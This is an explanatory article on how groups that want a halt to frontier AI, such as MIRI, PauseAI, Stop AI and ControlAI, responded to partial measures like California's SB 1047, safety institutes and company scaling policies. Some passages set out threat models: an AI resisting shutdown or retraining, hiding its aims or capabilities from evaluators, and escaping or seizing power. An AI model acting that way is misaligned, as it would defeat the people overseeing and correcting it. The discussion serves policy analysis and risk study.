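# How groups that expect AI extinction by default have treated partial AI laws such as SB 1047

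## The groups, their demands and the choice they faced

Extinction by default is the view that superhuman AI will most likely cause human extinction unless somebody stops its development. People who hold this view usually want a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more powerful general AI, whether temporary, conditional or permanent. No government has adopted one. Since 2023, legislatures have debated, and sometimes passed, partial measures, which are laws, standards and testing schemes that constrain AI development but let it continue. The best-known example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Groups that want a halt have had to decide, case by case, whether to support measures that they say leave most of the danger in place.

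Partial measures mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Statutes often identify these by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the law applies (commonly 10^26 arithmetic operations in American bills). Some governments run a safety institute, a body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A company may write a scaling policy, its own rule tying further training or release to safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the United States, every state AI law faces the threat of preemption, a federal rule that overrides state law or forbids states to make it.

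### From the premise to the demand

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, sets out the premise in *The Problem*, which starts from the leading AI companies' stated goal of building systems that can do anything a person can do. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. Computers kept improving at Go after they overtook people, and an AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. Human-level AI would therefore probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in every field.

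A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep pursuing an aim when things go wrong. For almost any aim, being switched off or retrained is a setback, while more resources and control help, so people who might interfere become obstacles even if the system bears them no malice. This matters mainly because, in MIRI's view, developers cannot choose the aim. Engineers do not write a neural network's goals. They train the network until its outputs score well, and a system that has merely learned what its makers reward can score as well as one that shares their purposes. Tests have the same weakness, because good behaviour from a system with no chance of taking over is little evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance.

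Engineers in other fields learn from failures, but MIRI argues that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Whatever method is used would therefore have to work on the first critical try.

Because of competition, careful developers cannot solve the problem by stopping on their own. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* calls this a tragedy of the commons, since the risks are global and no country has much incentive to pause alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's governance team, gives a rough estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It estimates that a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

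MIRI's research leaders conclude that the chance of extinction is "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, and that only an effective worldwide ban would be enough. They say that oversight in the United States, copied by a few allies, "will not suffice". By this reasoning, no state or national law could solve the problem, though one could still be a first step.

Much of this is disputed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. The main rival plan is to have early human-level AI do the alignment research needed to make stronger systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Scher and colleagues reply that the early systems would need to be trustworthy already, or else do useful work while untrustworthy, and that systems strong enough to solve the problem may also be dangerous. People who think present methods might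 work, given enough care, can expect a law that requires care to make AI a good deal safer, while those who think no known method works have much less to gain from testing and disclosure unless these lead to something stronger.

### Four organisations

MIRI is by far the oldest of the groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's account of its history, Yudkowsky soon concluded that aligning such a system would be a problem in itself, and the institute spent most of two decades on technical alignment research, changing its name in 2013. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time, and in 2023 they shifted much of their effort to public communication. MIRI (2024) described the new objective, "Shut it Down", as convincing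 the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. The institute planned to do this through writing, interviews and contact with policymakers, and it left protests to others. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website has since promoted a march in Washington for a treaty.

PauseAI is a protest movement with volunteers and national chapters, started by Joep Meindertsma in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and it later demonstrated at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit that November and at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024. It wants frontier AI development paused until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. PauseAI US is a legally separate California nonprofit, registered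 on 24 January 2024 according to PauseAI, so one group's position on a bill is not necessarily the other's.

Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, was founded in 2024 and is based in Oakland, California, according to Wikipedia's article *Stop AI*. Police have arrested some members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser explained a sit-in planned for 21 October that year and stressed that the group refuses to work with activists who are not peaceful. Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more capable than any one person across all domains. It hopes to win by drawing 3.5 per cent of the American population into peaceful protest, a figure it takes from research on campaigns against tyrannical governments.

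ControlAI directs most of its work at legislators. It was founded in 2023, according to Built In's *ControlAI*, a profile on a jobs site. It operates as a nonprofit in Britain and the United States, and its *About Us* page mentions draft bills for both countries, along with videos, press work and events. It demands a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. By its own count, it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, including members of the British Parliament, where it campaigns for binding limits.

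### Three versions of a halt

MIRI, PauseAI and Stop AI have each written proposals for what governments should do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. PauseAI's proposal (2024) is dated 9 October, and Stop AI's is undated.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | PauseAI's proposal | Stop AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the halt | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | When developers know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control; never, if alignment proves unsolvable | Never |
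| Forbidden training | Above 10^24 operations | Beyond GPT-4 (10^25 operations, 10^12 parameters or greater expected capability), unless someone can guarantee safety | Above 10^25 operations at first, then above 10^12 |
| Existing models | Stay in use | No demand to destroy them | Governments destroy those at GPT-4's level or above |
| Enforcement | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body | A treaty among all UN members and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency | National governments, the United States first |

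The MIRI draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could lawfully repeat that run. A bill with a threshold of 10^26 begins to apply at a hundred times the level at which MIRI would forbid training.

The draft focuses on hardware because governments can count chips more easily than they can inspect software. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), would have to move them into a monitored facility, and the technical body would track the production and sale of new ones. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on training computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation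 needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24 a little over four years later. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence regardless, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility involved by cyber or military means.

The conditions for lifting the halt remain open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues suggest an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single globally monitored project to build it. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they propose to reach it in stages. MIRI's own route to a halt thus begins with partial measures: joint commitments on the use of AI, domestic tracking of chips and limited sharing of information, followed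 by advance notice of major training runs.

PauseAI is even more open to partial laws. Its proposal calls on individual governments, California's in particular, to act at once, although it considers a global treaty necessary in the end. It also endorses measures that would only slow development: a ban on training with copyrighted material, and liability for developers when people use their systems to commit crimes. The next version, PauseAI (2025), asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems and no longer named GPT-4 in its headline demand.

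Stop AI rejects any condition for building AI smarter than people. It argues in its proposal that no experiment could show that such an AI will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. MIRI disagrees about the long run and says in its 2024 strategy that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. Stop AI's eventual limit of 10^12 operations looks like a mistake. The proposal compares it with the 80 teraflops of IBM's Watson computer, but that is a speed, and a machine running at that speed performs 10^12 operations in about a hundredth of a second. As a cap on total training, the limit would allow little beyond toy networks. Stop AI also wants a federal AI agency whose members must believe that controlling AGI is impossible, which would exclude anyone who hopes to make AGI safe by regulation.

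### Who actually expects extinction

Only MIRI fully fits the description of a group that expects AI to cause extinction by default. PauseAI's platform sets no minimum probability of extinction that supporters must accept, so a volunteer who puts the risk at 10 per cent can support its proposal as consistently as one who puts it at 90. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* relies on warnings from many scientists, whose views differ widely. Members' estimates also vary, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A commenter in the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* wished the group's people were less sure of doom, though this is only one person's impression. ControlAI writes that superintelligence "could" cause extinction. Stop AI's proposal describes extinction as a real chance in one place and a certainty in another, and it also gives mass unemployment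 and the loss of democracy as reasons for a ban.

The case for a halt does not require near-certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance would justify their treaty. All four groups demand a halt, but they differ on how likely they think extinction is.

Other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, Encode (an advocacy group started by students) and the Future of Life Institute, consider the risk serious but not near-certain. They wrote or sponsored many of the partial bills. Their tone can be very different from that of the groups that expect extinction by default. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, aims to maintain American leadership in AI, whereas Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

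The two camps still overlap. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, are both listed on ControlAI's website as endorsers of its campaign. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites a US poll in which 64 per cent took much the same view on safety. The call's condition for lifting the prohibition is close to MIRI's. The two camps can agree about superintelligence but still disagree about how much a modest law is worth in the meantime.

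### The letter of March 2023

The choice first came up over Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed.

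He thought a six-month moratorium would achieve very little, because AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023 and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He would have backed the moratorium if it had been the missing piece of a plan for survival, but he knew of no such plan. People hearing about the risk for the first time were concluding that perhaps nobody should build superhuman AI, and he believed they deserved to hear how bad the situation was, not that a six-month moratorium would fix it.

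He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would set a ceiling on training computation and lower it over time, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In a note added two days later, he wrote that he did not expect them to do any of this.

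Yudkowsky thought the measure proposed in the open letter was an improvement, but he declined to sign because the public also infers from a signature how large the signer believes the problem to be. Withholding his name did almost no harm, since one missing signature could not make the letter fail. But a bill may fail for lack of support, and a group that withholds its endorsement may then lose the improvement.

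Three arguments recur in these decisions. The stepping-stone argument is that a partial measure makes a later halt more likely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses the stepping-stone image for laws that are easier to pass but less directly useful, though Yudkowsky and Soares add that they have much more to say about the harder kind. The insufficiency argument is that a partial measure leaves the risk of extinction almost unchanged. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI feared that most legislation would end up "ground down into ineffective compromises". The legitimation argument is that a partial measure makes continued scaling look safe or approved, and so makes a halt less likely. MIRI has voiced a related suspicion about the companies, saying that their alignment work often seems to be a "fig leaf" against regulation. The stepping-stone and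 legitimation arguments rest on opposite predictions about politics, but a group can combine either with the insufficiency argument, which concerns the danger of extinction.

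## SB 1047 in California

SB 1047, which California's legislature debated in 2024, would have put legal duties on AI companies, whereas the 2023 letter had asked them to stop voluntarily. The bill gave the groups that want a halt an early chance to support or reject a binding law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it with three sponsoring organisations: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI shared widely. The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1.

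### The June text

*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, contains the bill with the committee's proposed amendments. This version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, or adjusting it with further training, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee estimated that training the most advanced models of the time had taken about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill would have applied to no existing model.

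To be covered by the bill, a model had to pass two thresholds, one for the number of operations used in training and one of $100 million for the cost. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, however capable it was. The committee recognized part of this problem and thought the legislature might have to revise the dollar figure later.

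The duties all concerned "critical harm". The bill defined this to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own, if the act would be a serious or violent felony when committed by a person, and any other harm of comparable severity. The definition did not mention extinction, but it would clearly have covered a lethal takeover by an AI system.

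Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely, even during training. The developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The protocol had to state the conditions for a shutdown and describe the tests that would supply this assurance in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers also had to explain how their tests accounted for the possibility of someone using the model to create another covered model, which is close to MIRI's worry about AI systems that help build their successors.

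After training the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards before using or releasing it. If an unreasonable risk remained, commercial or public use was illegal. From 2028 the developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

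The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off the training. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. A government enforcing a halt would need much the same records and the same ability to cut off training.

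The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. A court could also order the model shut down or deleted, but only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

The committee stressed that this was not a licensing scheme or a ban on AI above a certain size. Developers had to file documents with the state but could start training without waiting for approval.

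### The August amendments and the veto

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with another set of amendments, many of them along lines that Anthropic had suggested.

| | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid such a risk |
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; an existing state agency takes over some of its tasks |
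| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties |
| Civil penalties before any harm | Available | Only if there is an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost at least $10 million |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, wrote in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the changes to the bill broke his heart. He passed on a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz, who wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. She slightly overstated the change, because the office could still act against an imminent threat. A few of the changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and developers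 would have to publish a redacted version of the protocol, whereas the June version of the bill only required them to send the protocol to the state.

Both houses then passed the bill. The vote is usually given as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, although the Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* gives 49–15 and 29–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. When announcing the veto, the Office of Governor Newsom (2024) also reported that he had signed a different bill requiring the state's emergency services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties.

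According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also made a version of the legitimation argument in his veto message, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones "could give the public a false sense of security".

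The Astral Codex Ten post, a partisan account that draws on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, dismisses this reasoning and doubts that anyone really holds it. Some people do seriously worry about smaller models, as the much lower limit in MIRI's draft treaty shows. But they would normally want a lower threshold, and the veto left models of every size unregulated. In a statement published by Fortune (2024), Wiener similarly complained that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The next year, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower transparency bill, SB 53.

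### What the groups did

PauseAI US campaigned for the bill. On 12 August, three days before the Appropriations hearing, its executive director, Holly Elmore, and her colleague Felix De Simone published *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*. They asked readers to email the committee's chair and vice-chair and call their offices to ask that the committee advance the bill "without watering it down". They called SB 1047 a landmark bill that would help set a benchmark for AI safety and decrease existential risk. They hoped that other states would copy California and warned that without the bill the companies' "race to the bottom" would continue unchecked, but they did not mention a pause.

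The committee watered the bill down, but PauseAI US seems to have kept supporting it. In Doom Debates' *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate* (2024), a podcast episode published on 26 August, Elmore argued for the bill against Greg Tanaka, a city councilmember from Palo Alto. The episode's notes list PauseAI among the main supporters, along with Anthropic, one of the companies whose training runs PauseAI wants to pause.

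MIRI reported on the bill without taking sides. Its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly described the bill as a measure on whistleblower protection and risk assessment. MIRI noted that several leading AI companies opposed it, that some of their employees and many academics supported it, and that prediction markets gave it about an even chance of becoming law. The same issue linked to an interview in which Yudkowsky explains why he expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction, but it did not advise readers whether to write to the governor, who vetoed the bill thirteen days later.

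MIRI's priorities may explain this. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute put what hope it had in agreements between governments, not state laws on testing. But this is a guess, and there are other possible explanations, such as a shortage of staff who worked on legislation. Statements for or against the bill by Yudkowsky or Soares are also hard to find, though they may well have commented somewhere. Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the 2023 letter is weak evidence of what he thought of a bill with penalties.

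The committee's June analysis ends with a list of organisations that had taken a position on the bill. It has 39 supporters, including the sponsors. Several work on AI safety, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Others include a large trade union, the Latino Community Foundation and several startups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation would support the bill if the legislature amended it. The 19 outright opponents are mostly business associations, including one for companies that supply road barricades.

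MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI are not on the list. Their absence proves very little about their positions, because PauseAI US is also missing and was lobbying for the bill by August. It therefore doesn't settle what ControlAI or Stop AI thought of the bill.

Some individual scientists who took extinction seriously spoke more openly in support of the bill. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Bengio (2024) also defended it in Fortune as a light-touch first step, arguing that states had to act because Congress was gridlocked. After the August amendments, Marcus similarly said in the full title of his piece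 that the bill deserved a signature but would not be "nearly enough".

### Would "reasonable assurance" have worked as a ban?

If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to make a sufficiently advanced model safe, a developer could not honestly write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against critical harm from such a model. The June text of SB 1047 would have made it illegal to start training without that protocol, so the bill would have halted training of all such models above 10^26 operations until alignment research succeeded.

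An earlier version of SB 1047 told developers to refrain from training a covered model while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. In June the Assembly privacy committee replaced this duty with a general one to take "other reasonable measures". The committee also worried that "refrain" in the rule on release might only require developers to try their best, so it wrote in a flat prohibition. The amendments thus tightened the limits on releasing a dangerous model but loosened those on training one. For anyone who expects extinction by default, the limits on training matter more, because a superhuman system might escape or seize power before its developer releases it.

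The bill still required reasonable assurance before training, but a court would probably not have treated this as a ban. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so a developer could go ahead with some doubt. How much doubt was unclear, because the bill set no figure for acceptable risk. The bill also called for model jury instructions that included, as one factor, how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company as careful as its rivals could have cited their protocols in its defence, even if none of the companies knew how to make a model safe.

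Any lawsuit would also have been about a particular model. The argument for extinction by default concerns superintelligence, but the first developer to cross the threshold would have been defending a system trained with roughly ten times the computing power of those already in use. The developer could have offered test results and the harmless record of its earlier models as evidence. MIRI would discount that evidence, but in court its view would have been the opinion of one side's expert witnesses, and the developer would have brought its own.

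Still, the idea had some basis. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An attorney general could have asked why their companies were then certifying reasonable assurance under penalty of perjury. If a court had accepted that no available test could detect a model hiding its aims, the argument for a ban would have been strong. The June text left that possibility open, though nothing suggests the legislature intended it.

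Reasonable care is a more familiar standard. Nathan Calvin, who had helped to shape the bill, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already imposes this duty. It requires people to act as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. Under the August text, courts had to consider, among other things, whether a developer had consulted federal standards and how its safety plan compared with those of other companies.

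The change from an assurance standard to a care standard moved the legal question from the model to its developer's conduct. The assurance standard required a developer to have grounds for believing that the model would not be unreasonably dangerous, whereas under the care standard a developer who took all the usual precautions would have a good defence even if the remaining danger was large. Some of the old effect remained, because the August text still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a court could find that a reasonable person would not have gone ahead at all when no precaution was good enough. But a court would have been unlikely to find an entire industry negligent simply for carrying on.

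The limits on enforcement mattered at least as much. After August, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only if harm had occurred or a threat was imminent. That can work well for accidents a company expects to survive, because the prospect of a large penalty makes it careful. It does not work for extinction, because no company or court would remain. The exception for imminent threats helps only if somebody recognises the threat in time.

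### Feasibility

Opponents of the bill also argued that nobody could comply with it, though most of them wanted development to continue. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The version before June let developers exempt a model if they showed, before training it, that it lacked hazardous capabilities. The Chamber objected that developers could not test a model without first training it, so the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

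The committee removed the exemption, partly in response to this complaint. Every developer of a covered model would now write a protocol, train the model, test it and stop if the results were bad. This fixed the circularity but did not answer the broader objection that reliable tests might not exist. The AI Alliance, a coalition of AI developers and users, repeated in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the requirements were technically infeasible. Dean Ball wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill mandated safety standards "that simply do not exist", and he expected officials to make them up as they went along.

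The bill's supporters replied that it required little that was new. The committee pointed out that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures the developers already claimed to follow. Wiener said the bill was in line with the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others had made. Supporters could also point to the definition of reasonable assurance, which ruled out any demand for proof.

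This was a good reply to the companies, which had publicly promised safety testing and could hardly tell legislators that it was impossible. It was weaker against Ball, who had made no such promises. Ball and MIRI held similar views on the state of the science. Neither thought that anyone had an established way to show that a frontier model was safe. Ball concluded that the law should not require companies to show this, while MIRI concludes that companies should not build the models. The sponsors' position depended on imperfect tests being good enough to reduce the risk.

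### The charge of a hidden agenda

Some opponents believed that the bill's modest duties hid a much larger plan. Calvin thought this explained why the opposition was so intense. He said that people who read the text found less in it than the uproar had led them to expect, but that part of the fear was that the bill was a first step towards shutting down AI development. Ball made a narrower charge about open models, which anyone can download and modify. He wrote that everybody knew where the bill was heading on them, and that he wished its supporters were more transparent about it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* admitted that the bill would ban no existing open model, but predicted that it would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

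The large AI companies' positions on SB 1047 fit badly with the rival theory that they were using it to crush smaller competitors. The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that no major AI company supported the bill and that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against it. Anthropic became cautiously supportive after the amendments, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

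The theory about extinction has more evidence behind it, since people who feared extinction undoubtedly helped start and promote SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety exists largely because of that risk. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, an acquaintance of its author explained AI risk to Wiener some months before Wiener took up the subject. PauseAI US, which lobbied for the bill, wants to stop frontier training.

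The bill's supporters hardly hid their concern about extinction, however. The committee's official analysis opens with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warn of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". It also reproduces the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Elmore and De Simone gave existential risk as a reason for the bill in their first sentence about it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, which sponsored the bill, were more discreet in their letters to the committee. The passages it quoted discuss public safety and national security and do not mention extinction. A suspicious reader could suspect concealment, but any legislator who opened the analysis would have seen the word "extinction" on the first page.

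The bill's text is poor evidence for a secret plan to stop AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked Wiener who would decide which risks were unreasonable. He replied that the bill was "not hardcore" and that he had rejected a licensing requirement, even though some chief executives wanted one. Someone planning to halt AI would have had good reason to include one, because a state that issues licences can also stop issuing them. The June amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to build a kill switch into models that others had downloaded.

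Supporters argued that people who did not expect extinction could still back SB 1047 because they worried about engineered pandemics or attacks on the power grid. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that people did not have to share Yudkowsky's pessimism to support the bill. He thought that to someone who did share it, the bill might look like tissue paper in the path of a tank, which would give the people with the most extreme fears some of the weakest reasons to be excited about it.

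The makeup of the coalition partly supports this. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes academics, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions and the National Organization for Women. According to Ball, some members of the actors' union who supported the bill dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and simply disliked AI. The public also favoured the bill, though the margin depended on the question. The sponsors claimed the support of 77 per cent of California voters, while a poll that both sides had worded together found 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

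### After the veto

It is hard to find a published judgement by Elmore on whether PauseAI US was right to back the bill. PauseAI, at least, did not give up on state action, since the appeal to California in its proposal dates from ten days after the veto.

Other supporters argued more about whom to ally with. Astral Codex Ten reports that several warned the industry had rejected the lightest bill it would ever see. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should now join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind one large AI bill. Ball urged them not to. He had opposed SB 1047 but regarded most of them as friends of technology, and he suggested splitting the bill into smaller measures on audits, transparency and whistleblowers. The Astral Codex Ten post is more open to the alliance. Its author hoped that a public fight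 with AI companies had made it harder for socialist writers to maintain their long-held suspicion that talk of extinction was a way of advertising the companies' products.

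## Safety institutes, model testing and company scaling policies

SB 1047 would have required safety testing and outside audits by law, but governments and companies had already started testing without such a requirement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI) on 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's job was to monitor AI development and risks and share its findings worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023).

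### What a safety institute does

AISI has no power to block a release, and it depends on companies to let it see their models beforehand. Sunak announced at the summit that AI labs would give governments early access, but Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that there were few details. AISI's American counterpart signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI access beforehand.

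*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI's technical governance team, describes the usual testing procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to complete them. If it succeeds, somebody has to act on the result, for instance by withholding the model or pausing training until the developer has dealt with the risk. AISI makes its tests deliberately permissive. It gives models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters to find out what they can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks (*Incident Report*, 2026).

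A model that breaks into a practice server can certainly break into servers of that kind, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and their tests would miss it one time in ten. If the model fails every task, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if the tests would miss the capability nine times in ten, because the evaluators prompted the model badly or because it hid what it could do, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. The test report would look the same in both cases, and evaluators seldom know which case they are in.

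### The dispute before Bletchley

Scaling policies tie a company's decisions to test results of this kind. METR, a testing organisation then called ARC Evals, explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). A developer states which dangerous capabilities its current protections can handle, tests for worse ones, and commits to pausing if they appear before the protections improve. For example, if a model could help build biological weapons, its developer would have to secure it well enough to stop terrorists from stealing it, or else stop building further models with that capability. METR added that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause for a model that could cause human extinction.

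Anthropic had already adopted a policy of this kind, and the British government wanted other companies to follow. It asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. On 27 October it released a paper that recommended "responsible capability scaling", according to a press release reproduced by UKPOL.

ControlAI, formed that month, campaigned against responsible scaling altogether. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that the policies only looked cautious and would have let companies keep scaling without limits, although the companies themselves put the chance of AGI wiping out humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. A campaign truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, told the Guardian in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster',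 expert fears* (2023) that responsible scaling would let politicians go home and say they had done something when "the actual policy is nothing". He wanted a complete moratorium on AGI.

Leahy was making the legitimation argument, and his company had close links to ControlAI. Andrea Miotti listed both organisations as his affiliations in *Taking control* (2023). The paper rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient and proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, along with a multinational consortium to put AGI under democratic oversight. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023).

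ControlAI claims that it won. By its account, the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies, and Sunak refused to use the term even when asked about it directly. It is hard to tell how much of this was ControlAI's doing. The government had endorsed the idea in its own paper days before the summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, which are much the same thing as scaling policies.

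MIRI took a milder view in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares's review of the companies' policies on the eve of the summit. Soares agreed with ControlAI that nobody could scale frontier AI responsibly at the time, and he gave every company an F, though he thought Anthropic's policy was the best and Meta's the worst. He still welcomed companies writing down when they would pause, as "a first step" towards not advancing at all. But he objected that even the most careful companies planned to keep scaling by default unless some vaguely described danger appeared. He wanted them to go further only if they had a pressing reason.

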